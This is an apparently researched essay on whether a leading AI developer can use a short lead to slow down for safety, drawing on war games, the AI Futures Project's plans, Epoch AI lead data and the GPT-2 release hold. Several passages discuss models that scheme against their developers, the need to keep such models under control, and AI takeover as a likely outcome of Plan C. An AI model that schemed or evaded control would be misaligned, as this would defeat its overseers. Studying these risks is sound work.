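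*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of the game. It draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, a large number for this field. Because it reports what the organisers noticed, and several of them had designed the game, it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

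Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) described a version that takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, playing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The designers told Axios that this concern had been rising over time. These teams resemble the desperate follower in Stafford and colleagues' model. If real governments reacted like this, a leader could not count on using its lead for safety research undisturbed. It might have to convince its rivals, before they attacked, that it had slowed down.

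### How far to trust the games

Some evidence supports using role-play to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices were very poor at forecasting what the parties to a conflict would do when asked to imagine themselves in the parties' place. Groups that acted out the roles and responded to one another were much more accurate. The researchers could compare those forecasts with what really happened, but nobody can yet do that for a race to AGI.

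Players also need to know what the people they represent care about. Many participants in Intelligence Rising had some idea of what an American president wants, but knew much less about the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory. This is a serious weakness because the decision to use a lead for safety would often fall to a company. The designers also asked players to be adventurous, with roughly one action in ten being something the player thought only 10 percent likely. This helps uncover possibilities nobody had considered, but it makes dramatic moves more common than they should be in a forecast.

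Players are not harmed if the simulated world ends, which could make them more reckless than a real leader, especially if they are curious to see what the most advanced technologies do. But they also have no investors to satisfy and no staff who might leave, so they give up less by pausing than a company would. It is hard to know which effect matters more.

The organisers of a simulation game decide what a pause achieves. In the early games, the facilitator judged the results of most actions, sometimes using a random number. A facilitator who believes that six months of safety research would make AGI much safer will reward a leader for stopping, while one who thinks the problem can't be solved in that time will not. Players who conclude that pausing works may therefore be picking up the facilitator's opinion. Avin and colleagues tried to limit this influence by following the research closely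 and asking players to challenge the outcomes after each game.

The AI Futures Project has a tabletop exercise that it runs on request and lets others run. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, have taken part. According to a reader's guide to *AI 2027*, the project's best-known scenario, roughly 25 exercises went into writing it. Neither figure measures how many players in the lead slowed down. Because the exercises helped shape the scenario, agreement between the two would not be independent evidence that either is right.

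In some simulations, nobody plays the rival. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of them, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one scenario, Two Moonshots, after six runs. Participants advise the US president and learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The exercise can show how American advisers react when a competitor speeds up, but not whether China would slow down in return for an American pause, because the organisers write China's moves.

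## Plans to spend a lead during an intelligence explosion, and estimates of what it would buy

The role-play games left players to decide what to do with a lead. Several AI strategists have written plans for when a careful leader should slow down and how it should use the time. They disagree about whether to start now or wait until AI is doing much of the research, and about whether one company could do any good by slowing down alone.

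### Keeping the lead until late

AI can do more of the safety work if a company pauses later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI systems do as much research as people, their research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have 25 times as much AI labour for safety work during a one-month pause as it would have had a year earlier. Its researchers could also study models that are closer to the dangerous ones.

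An early pause may have no lasting benefit. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers what happens when a government suddenly lifts a limit on the computing power companies may use for training. If companies can quickly get back to where they would have been without the limit, a burst of progress follows. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that stopping early means learning less about when the critical period will come. It recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

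But people do not speed up along with AI. They still have to understand what AI researchers have produced before relying on it, and governments need time to argue and decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who believed that the American government would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that unless the world first improves its security, governance and risk management, it won't be able to slow down later, when it matters most.

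A leader that waits to spend its lead also has to recognise when to do so. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warns against both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if full automation comes later.

### From AI 2027 to Plan C

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed an early version of the strategy for countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the United States should keep a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could give up some of that lead during the intelligence explosion if safety work needed the time.

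The AI Futures Project told a similar story in one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025). A fictional company, OpenBrain, finds out its best model is working against it. It shuts the model down, goes back to an older one and builds successors that are easier to understand. Meanwhile, the US government gives OpenBrain computing power from its American rivals to keep it ahead of China. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. The project said it did not endorse many of the choices in this ending.

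In July 2026 the project recommended Plan A in *AI 2040*. The project also sketched four alternatives, which differ mainly in who agrees to slow down. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists them.

| Plan | What happens | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| S | An international agreement halts development indefinitely | No fixed limit |
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and verify that both are doing so | About ten years |
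| B | The United States goes as slowly as it can without losing to China, and tries to hold China back | Depends on how far behind China is |
| C | A responsible company slows down alone | Part of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | The leading company races, and its safety staff do what they can | Almost none |

Plan C is the lead-then-slow strategy. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and a co-author wrote what they describe as a very rough draft of a roadmap for it. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary by another writer, divides the roadmap into four phases.

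In the first phase, AI is too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research. The second phase begins when AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. By then, models may be scheming against their developers, so the company has to keep them under control while getting as much safety work out of them as it can.

The third phase, the pause, should begin when models are capable enough to take over AI research and the related safety work, whether or not anyone can trust them to. The company then stops making its models more capable in general and spends its lead on making them trustworthy and better at safety work. In the fourth phase, the company hands over to the AI systems, which do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. The pause should use most, but not all, of the lead, because the AI systems will also need time to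 be careful.

A company that did this, and gave its reasons at the time, would pass all five tests in the first section. Greenblatt and his co-author allow for exceptions. The company might have to stop sooner if its control methods would fail before its models reached the threshold, and it could start early if its lead were unusually long. If poor security means that China is advancing mainly by using leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows China, so the leader loses almost none of its lead by slowing early.

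The roadmap describes AI takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan", because a lead of up to a year is too short to make anyone confident that the models are safe. Greenblatt and his co-author expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan calls for, pushing past the threshold without stopping and gradually losing control as AI research becomes too fast for people to follow.

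Greenblatt and his co-author also consider a company that drops out of the race. It could put all its resources into safety, share what it learned, and show governments that it was serious. But they doubt that a chief executive would allow this, and they suspect that rivals might not use the safety methods the company shared. They admit that the second belief is a convenient one for a leader.

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is another plan for a responsible developer, which it calls Magma. Magma's only goal is to prevent disasters on the scale of a takeover, even if that requires dangerous actions. The plan is a loose playbook that nobody could enforce, so, like Plan C, it depends on the leader still wanting to be careful when the time comes.

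### Plans that need more than a lead

Plan A delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory system with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, American officials see that they have little control over AI while the race continues, but their analysts insist that China would keep going if the United States slowed down alone.

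The Japanese technology site ITmedia gives a timetable in *Avoiding ruin from AI requires a US–China agreement*. In 2029 the US and China would stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035 they would let AI improve gradually, but not beyond the level of top human experts. They would keep that ceiling until 2039 while researchers work out how to train honest AI and check that it is safe. In 2040 they would relax the rules.

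Plan A does not require either side to give up its lead, because both slow down. The difficulty is getting them to agree. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. The AI Futures Project itself presents the plan as what should happen but does not predict that it will.

Plan B applies if the negotiations fail. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for a deal. The United States should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Lifland would therefore spend some of the American lead early, on diplomacy, whereas Plan C saves a company's lead for research on its most capable models.

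### What a waiting period would buy

Lifland's reply, published the day after Amodei recommended a 60–90 day waiting period, estimates how much time this and Anthropic's own measures would gain.

The estimates come from a computer model that the AI Futures Project uses to predict when AI will reach various milestones. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes a version whose milestones run from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The model tracks the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the growth rate depends on the supply of computing power and human labour, and on how much of the research AI does. The project estimates how far away full automation of coding is by using companies' revenue and how much AI already speeds up researchers.

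Lifland reports how much later two milestones would arrive with a waiting period than without one:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the range around them is wide. They also depend on generous assumptions. The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. If companies could use minor upgrades immediately, the delay would be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that the rule stays in force throughout the intelligence explosion, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

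The second milestone is delayed further because the delays add up. In the author's simple example, which uses invented numbers, each new model takes six months of research at today's speed and makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before did. Without a waiting period, four successive models take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months. With a two-month wait, researchers start each model with an older assistant, so the last three take 4.7, 3.3 and 2.4 months. Each wait adds two-thirds of a month, for a total delay of two months.

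In general, a wait of w costs w(1 − 1/r) if the new model makes research r times as fast and the next model takes longer than w to build. When models improve in many small steps and the wait is short, the total delay is roughly

w × ln R,

where R is how many times faster research has become since the rule began. The delay equals the waiting period when research is 2.7 times as fast, and is twice as long when research is 7.4 times as fast. Lifland's figures for the 14-day rule have the same pattern, with a delay of about one waiting period at the first milestone and two at the second, though his model is much more detailed.

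Even the longer rule gains less than half the 12-month delay in Gan's scenario. Lifland supports it as a first step but wants a longer wait.

### Why postponing one training run buys so little

Lifland considers Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining less important than a 14-day waiting period would be if Anthropic kept it up. His median estimate is that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

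A company that postpones a big training run can continue most of its research. *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute* divides a company's research computing power into three parts: experiments, running AI researchers and the final training of new models. Greenblatt told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that, very roughly, OpenAI used half of its computing power for experiments, a quarter for big training runs and a quarter for customers. On those figures, a company that stopped all its big training runs would still use two-thirds of its research computing power, and it could move the idle third to experiments.

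The company recovers some of the lost time when the run starts, because its algorithms have improved during the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. Six weeks of that progress would make the same chips about 13 percent more effective.

The company loses six weeks of help from the new model. The formula for a single wait gives a loss of two or three days if that model would have made research 5 to 8 percent faster than the existing one, and two weeks if 50 percent faster. The same postponement therefore slows a company more when AI is doing more of the research, which is another reason to save such measures for later.

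Lasting limits on computing power have a much larger effect. *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research computing power would go through the intelligence explosion about six times more slowly (likely range 3.5 to 8). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model that rules out an explosion driven by better software alone. In it, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete), whereas delaying one run leaves that growth almost unchanged.

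### Whether a few months are enough

The AI Futures Project doubts that a lead is long enough to do what most people would want from it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

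The usual reply is that AI could fit years of research into months. If the work would take three years at today's pace and the leader has three months, AI would have to make it go 12 times as fast. But if people must do a fifth of the work at their own speed, the whole can go at most five times as fast, and three months would cover at most 15 months of work. Greenblatt and his co-author expect human understanding to be the main limit at about the point where the leader would pause, so this is a serious obstacle for Plan C.

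These plans therefore aim for less than a full solution. The pause has to produce AI systems that people can trust with the next stage of safety research, and those systems would then do the rest. This makes the task shorter, but the plans depend heavily on judging correctly whether the first systems can be trusted, because a mistake about them would carry over to everything they build.

A leader could also use its few months to seek an agreement with others that would give it more time. Greenblatt and his co-author suggest using AI to develop ways to verify an international agreement, and to produce demonstrations that would convince governments of the danger. If this led to something like Plan A, a short lead would have produced years of extra time. Lifland's objection is a convincing reply to anyone who expects a lead alone to make AI safe, but even a short pause might reduce the risk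 or make an agreement more likely.

### Whether the strategy speeds up the race

A developer has to race to get a lead, and its rivals respond. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. He adds that a company can set an example of good practice from second place, so influence over rivals does not by itself justify being first.

Followers also benefit directly from what leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. On those figures, American progress has brought Chinese AI forward by about seven months. But this dependence also means that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers, so the lead would shrink less than it otherwise would. ChinaTalk concludes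 that limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

Whether racing to gain a lead is worth it depends on how much more useful a late month is than an early one. Suppose one developer's racing brings the dangerous period six months closer and gains it a three-month lead. The world loses six early months and gains three late ones, so a late month has to be worth more than two early months. If there is only an even chance that the leader will actually slow down, a late month has to be worth more than four. Late months might well be that valuable for research done mostly by AI, but they are unlikely to be that valuable for passing laws or negotiating treaties, which go at much the same speed whatever AI can do.

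A country can avoid some of this problem if it gains its lead by slowing the follower. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and training on the outputs of American models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also favours extending the American lead, to gain time and strengthen the country's position in negotiations. Slowing China doesn't require American companies to go faster, but it could increase enmity between the two countries and so make the race more dangerous. It also doesn't widen one American company's lead over another.

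### Whether a safe lead is also a dominant one

A lead long enough for years of careful work could also let its owner dominate everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Solving the safety problem would not remove the danger of a human takeover and could make one easier, because an obedient AI would do what the people controlling it wanted.

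A lead of the same number of months also gives more power as progress speeds up. If the leader and the follower are on the same path and AI research labour grows 25-fold a year, a leader three months ahead has about 2.2 times the follower's AI labour, and a leader 12 months ahead has 25 times as much. Rivals would have reason to fear such a gap, as some teams did in Intelligence Rising, even if the leader promised to use it for safety. *Please don't win the AI race* argues that trying to win would be disastrous for Americans even if their superintelligence were obedient and in the right hands, and asks readers to imagine how they would feel if China were ahead.

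Spending the lead partly addresses the danger, because a leader that slows down lets the follower come closer and has less power over it. The danger is greater when a leader builds a large lead and keeps it. But rivals may still be building unsafe AI after Plan C's pause, and the roadmap considers several ways to deal with them. The leader could share its safety methods if they take few enough resources for others to use, stay ahead of everyone, press for regulation, or sabotage its competitors, which could include taking over the world.

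Plan A avoids relying on one developer's good intentions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, sets out its principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan would require data centres that train frontier models to publish their training methods and safety techniques for everyone to use, and would spread AI widely among companies and countries. This openness would make it hard for any company to get far enough ahead to dominate the others, or to have much of a lead to spend on safety.

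## How long leads in AI have lasted and how they shrink

Plan C assumes that a responsible company will have a lead of 1 to 12 months. OpenAI led by about a year with GPT-4, but since then the leading developer has typically been about three months ahead of its nearest rival.

### Time in first place

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Epoch has calculated how long each model had the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the lead by June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

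The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that Epoch AI chose because it can compare students who sat different exams. Every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, B. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − B))),

where k is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If k is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score about 73 percent. Epoch looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, a procedure set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

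New results can change old scores. When Epoch AI published its record of leaders in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00. In Epoch's data from 1 September, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.48 to 161.71, so by the revised scores it had led since its release on 9 June. That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty, since the 90 percent interval for each model is about six points wide.

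GPT-4's long run also ended by a small margin, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. If Opus had scored slightly worse, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro would have been the first rival to pass GPT-4, in May 2024, after 14 months. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, and it thinks several runs since GPT-4 would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

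### From time in first place to months of lead

A model's time in first place is a poor measure of its developer's lead, because the model that replaces it may come from the same company. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". In the September data, eight of the 17 changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. OpenAI as a company led for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025. Google led for 16 days between the first two periods and 23 days between the last two.

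Those long runs exaggerate OpenAI's lead, since a company can stay in front for six months with a rival always a few weeks behind. A better measure is how soon a rival catches up, which the author calculated from Epoch's September scores and release dates. The table shows how long competitors took to beat the score of each of six leading OpenAI models.

| Leading model | Released | First model from any rival to score higher | First Chinese model to score higher |
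|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, after 12 months | Qwen2.5-72B, after 18 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 3 months | Qwen3 (July 2025 version), after 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 7 months | Kimi K2.5, after 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 3 months | GLM-5.1, after 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, after 4 months | Kimi K3, after 7 months |
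| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, after 3 months | None by 1 September, after 6 months |

Sixteen models took first place after GPT-4 and had lost it to a rival by September 2026. Their median lead was 90 days, nearly twice the median time in first place. Individual figures are less reliable than the median. For example, o3's seven-month lead would have been less than three months if xAI's Grok 4 had scored 0.2 points higher in July 2025.

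Amodei's own estimate is similar. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Describing the race as close helped his argument that Anthropic's six-week training delay was a substantial sacrifice, but Epoch's scores support him. Six weeks is almost half of a 90-day lead, though the delay would use up that much only if it set Anthropic's progress back by the full six weeks. Lifland estimated a setback of two or three days.

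The race was still close in the autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a separate index, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later took the lead, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### The gap with China and with open models

American developers have had longer leads over Chinese ones. Amodei said the gap was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the Chinese models in the table took seven to nine months to pass the American models released since December 2024. DeepSeek was faster in one important case. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than both 130 days later.

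Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had been four months behind the best closed models on average, and 8 points lower on the index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap represents about seven months of progress, not four.

One likely reason is that the size of a gap depends on whether it is measured back from the follower's latest model or forward from the leader's. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored slightly less than GPT-5.4 Pro had in March, so Moonshot seemed to be a little over four months behind. But no Chinese model had caught up with GPT-5.4 Pro by September, so the American lead in March was at least six months. A leader planning a pause needs to know how long the follower will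 take to catch up, which it can only know for certain once the follower has done so.

### How followers catch up

Epoch's scores show when a follower caught up but not how, and companies seldom admit to copying. Any account of the different methods of catching up therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what each would give a follower.

The simplest way a leader helps its rivals is by proving that something can be done. A company may hesitate to spend a year and a lot of computing power on an idea that might fail. Once a competitor has made it work, the risk is much lower, even if the competitor explains nothing. DeepSeek could see from OpenAI's reasoning models that the approach was worth pursuing. Holding back a model prevents this only if the developer also keeps quiet about it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities on its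 own, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recounts. Rivals learned from the announcement that this was possible while Anthropic was still keeping the model from the public.

That is awkward for a company that wants credit for restraint. If it explains at the time why it is holding a model back, it will probably have to describe what the model can do.

Papers and technical reports can show a follower which methods worked, so it can skip many failed experiments. Holding back a model doesn't prevent this unless the company also stops publishing. Sharing safety methods, which the Plan C roadmap suggests a leader might do, could also reveal something about how the leader's models work.

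In distillation, a follower trains its own model on answers from the leader's model. The follower needs access to that model but doesn't need to know how the leader trained it. The follower's own model must be reasonably good to begin with, and copying answers won't necessarily teach it everything the original can do. A release hold blocks distillation almost completely because outsiders can't collect answers, though customers with early access could still pass some on.

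After releasing a model, a developer can make distillation harder but can't prevent it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters for several kinds of request, including attempts at distillation. The Decoder explains that when a filter is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said fewer than 5 percent of sessions were affected. Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8 percent of its test tasks, mostly science questions, so the filters also affect legitimate users. To avoid detection, a patient copier could spread its questions over many accounts and make them look like ordinary work.

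RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American ones have made distillation harder. Epoch's data up to August 2026 do not show this. Chinese developers took nine months to pass o3 but five to pass GPT-5.3 Codex, released ten months after o3. Stronger barriers may have had an effect since August.

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Companies rarely publish those failures. Holding back a model's release cannot prevent this. Former staff may forget details or be bound by confidentiality agreements, and their new employer still has to build the model, so departures would usually shorten a lead without ending it.

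Theft can end a lead at once. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model immediately, without its safeguards, and train it further. Holding back a model's release doesn't prevent this, because the weights are still on the developer's computers. Pausing training helps a little, because it delays the creation of a better model to steal. Amodei said that improving security for the weights was one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's six-week delay.

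A release hold can therefore make a lead longer. Suppose a follower can match a new model by copying it within four months of its release, or match it independently eight months after the leader finishes it. If the leader releases the model immediately, its lead is four months. If it waits three months, its lead is seven. Holding the model for more than four months adds nothing to the lead, because the follower would match it independently after eight. Throughout, the leader can use the model for its own research. Amodei's claim that the Mythos hold used up much of Anthropic's lead is therefore harder to assess, because the hold reduced sales but also kept competitors from copying the model.

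### Not knowing who is ahead

A company knows what its own unreleased models can do but usually has to judge its rivals by what they have released. The public record has the same gap. Epoch AI has no results from its own tests for models that companies use only internally. Its data list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not independently evaluate the later Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Epoch's index has OpenAI in first place from December 2025 to June 2026, but Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April, so nobody can tell from the index which company was ahead that spring.

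The time a model stays hidden before release can be as long as the lead itself. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, almost four months later. OpenAI chose to announce the model early, but could have kept it secret until release.

Suppose a company's best internal model is three months ahead of anything its rivals have released, and the closest rival has between zero and four months of unreleased progress, with every amount equally likely. There is a one in four chance that the company is already behind. If it pauses for a month, there is another one in four chance that the pause puts it behind, and a one in two chance that it stays ahead. Judging only by public releases, the company would expect to be two months ahead after the pause.

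Two companies can also both believe they are ahead. If they are level and each has two months of unreleased progress, each sees a two-month lead when it compares its own internal model with the other's public one. This mistake would be fortunate if it made both feel safe enough to slow down. But executives know how much they are hiding, so they will probably suspect their rivals of hiding as much. If each assumes the worst, both will hurry, even if one has enough of a lead to slow down.

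Better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. In September, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index fell from five points to two and then to zero within about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* explains that the evaluator had changed which tests it used. Which model leads also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that in November Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon by almost nine percentage points on a coding benchmark but lost to it by 2.5 points on business workflows. The coding result is more relevant to a company worried about recursive self-improvement.

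Companies also choose which comparisons to advertise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

A leader this unsure of its position has reason to prefer short pauses that it can end quickly. Like the leader in the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, it may assume that its lead is small and do less safety work than its actual lead allows. It might also wait for a clearer lead before slowing down, but it may never get one, because the typical lead is three months and up to four months of progress can be hidden.

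Outside evaluators with access to several companies' unreleased models could tell a leader how far ahead it is. This would help most if the lead turned out to be large. Emery and colleagues' model suggests that revealing a small lead could make the companies race harder, and most leads since GPT-4 have been small.

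## Models held back before ChatGPT: GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three companies had each kept a strong language model from the public for months or years. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, Google with its chatbot LaMDA until early 2023, and Anthropic with the first version of Claude in 2022. All three companies delayed release, but there is no sign that any of them slowed work on more capable models, so none of these cases fully counts as spending a lead on safety.

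| Test | GPT-2 | LaMDA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the developer ahead? | Yes | Probably, in chatbots | Probably at first, doubtful from August 2022 |
| Did it slow something it could have continued? | Release only | Release only, and the model may not have been ready | Release only |
| Did it give safety as the reason then? | Yes, from the first day | Yes, along with reputation | In public, only as the hold was ending |
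| Did the time go into safety work? | Yes, mainly on misuse | Partly | Anthropic says so |
| Did it give up time to followers? | No sign of it | It lost first place in chatbots, but not on purpose | It probably lost customers, but no research time that anyone has shown |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It beat the records on several language benchmarks, so OpenAI had good reason to think it was ahead. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It also withheld the training data and code.

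OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. MIT Technology Review noted that the idea of releasing larger versions in stages came only in May. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", although the February announcement had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

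The table shows how the field changed during those nine months. Parameters are a model's weights, and more of them usually made a model more capable.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What others had done |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar model, Grover, and withheld its larger versions |
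| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Others had already released larger models |

OpenAI used the time for research on misuse, much of it with outside partners. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed, in tests with four ideologies, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers thought the model's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. They also had people rate the credibility of text from each version of the model out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full one.

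Work on detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, because most text is genuine. If one article in 100 is synthetic and a detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly, then out of 10,000 articles it flags 95 synthetic ones and 495 real ones, so 84 percent of its alarms are false. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about 9 percent would be false.

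Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy that anyone could download. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe the work in *OpenGPT-2*, which appeared soon after the August release. The students had no earlier experience with language models, and they estimated that the computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that researchers needed large models to detect synthetic text. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account from around June, suggests that the work was still awkward, because its author had to solve many problems with Google's chips by trial and error.

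The students also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had withheld, and their public version became a standard resource. Four years later, it was getting almost 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

The hold kept a full-size GPT-2 from the general public for about six months. In roughly its last two months, the hold withheld little that people could not get elsewhere, and OpenAI said it continued in order to give the field a complete test case. The example had some influence on other developers, including the makers of Grover. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. In most of the race models, a leader's restraint is worth more if rivals copy it. Several developers copied OpenAI's,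 although they had little to lose by waiting.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. That could mean the caution worked, it was unnecessary, or OpenAI could not see the misuse. Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who helped make it, compared forecasts like those behind it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, training a model like GPT-2 cost around $20. A discussion of Clark's essay, *GPT2, Five Years On*, stresses that people linked to governments should track AI capabilities, since many policy disagreements stem from different assumptions about the speed of progress.

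Holding back GPT-2 didn't slow OpenAI's research or stop the company from using its progress to raise money for more research. In a book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that it had already built a somewhat larger model by April 2019. Staff demonstrated the model to Bill Gates, whose doubts stood in the way of an investment by Microsoft, and he was impressed enough for the deal to go ahead.

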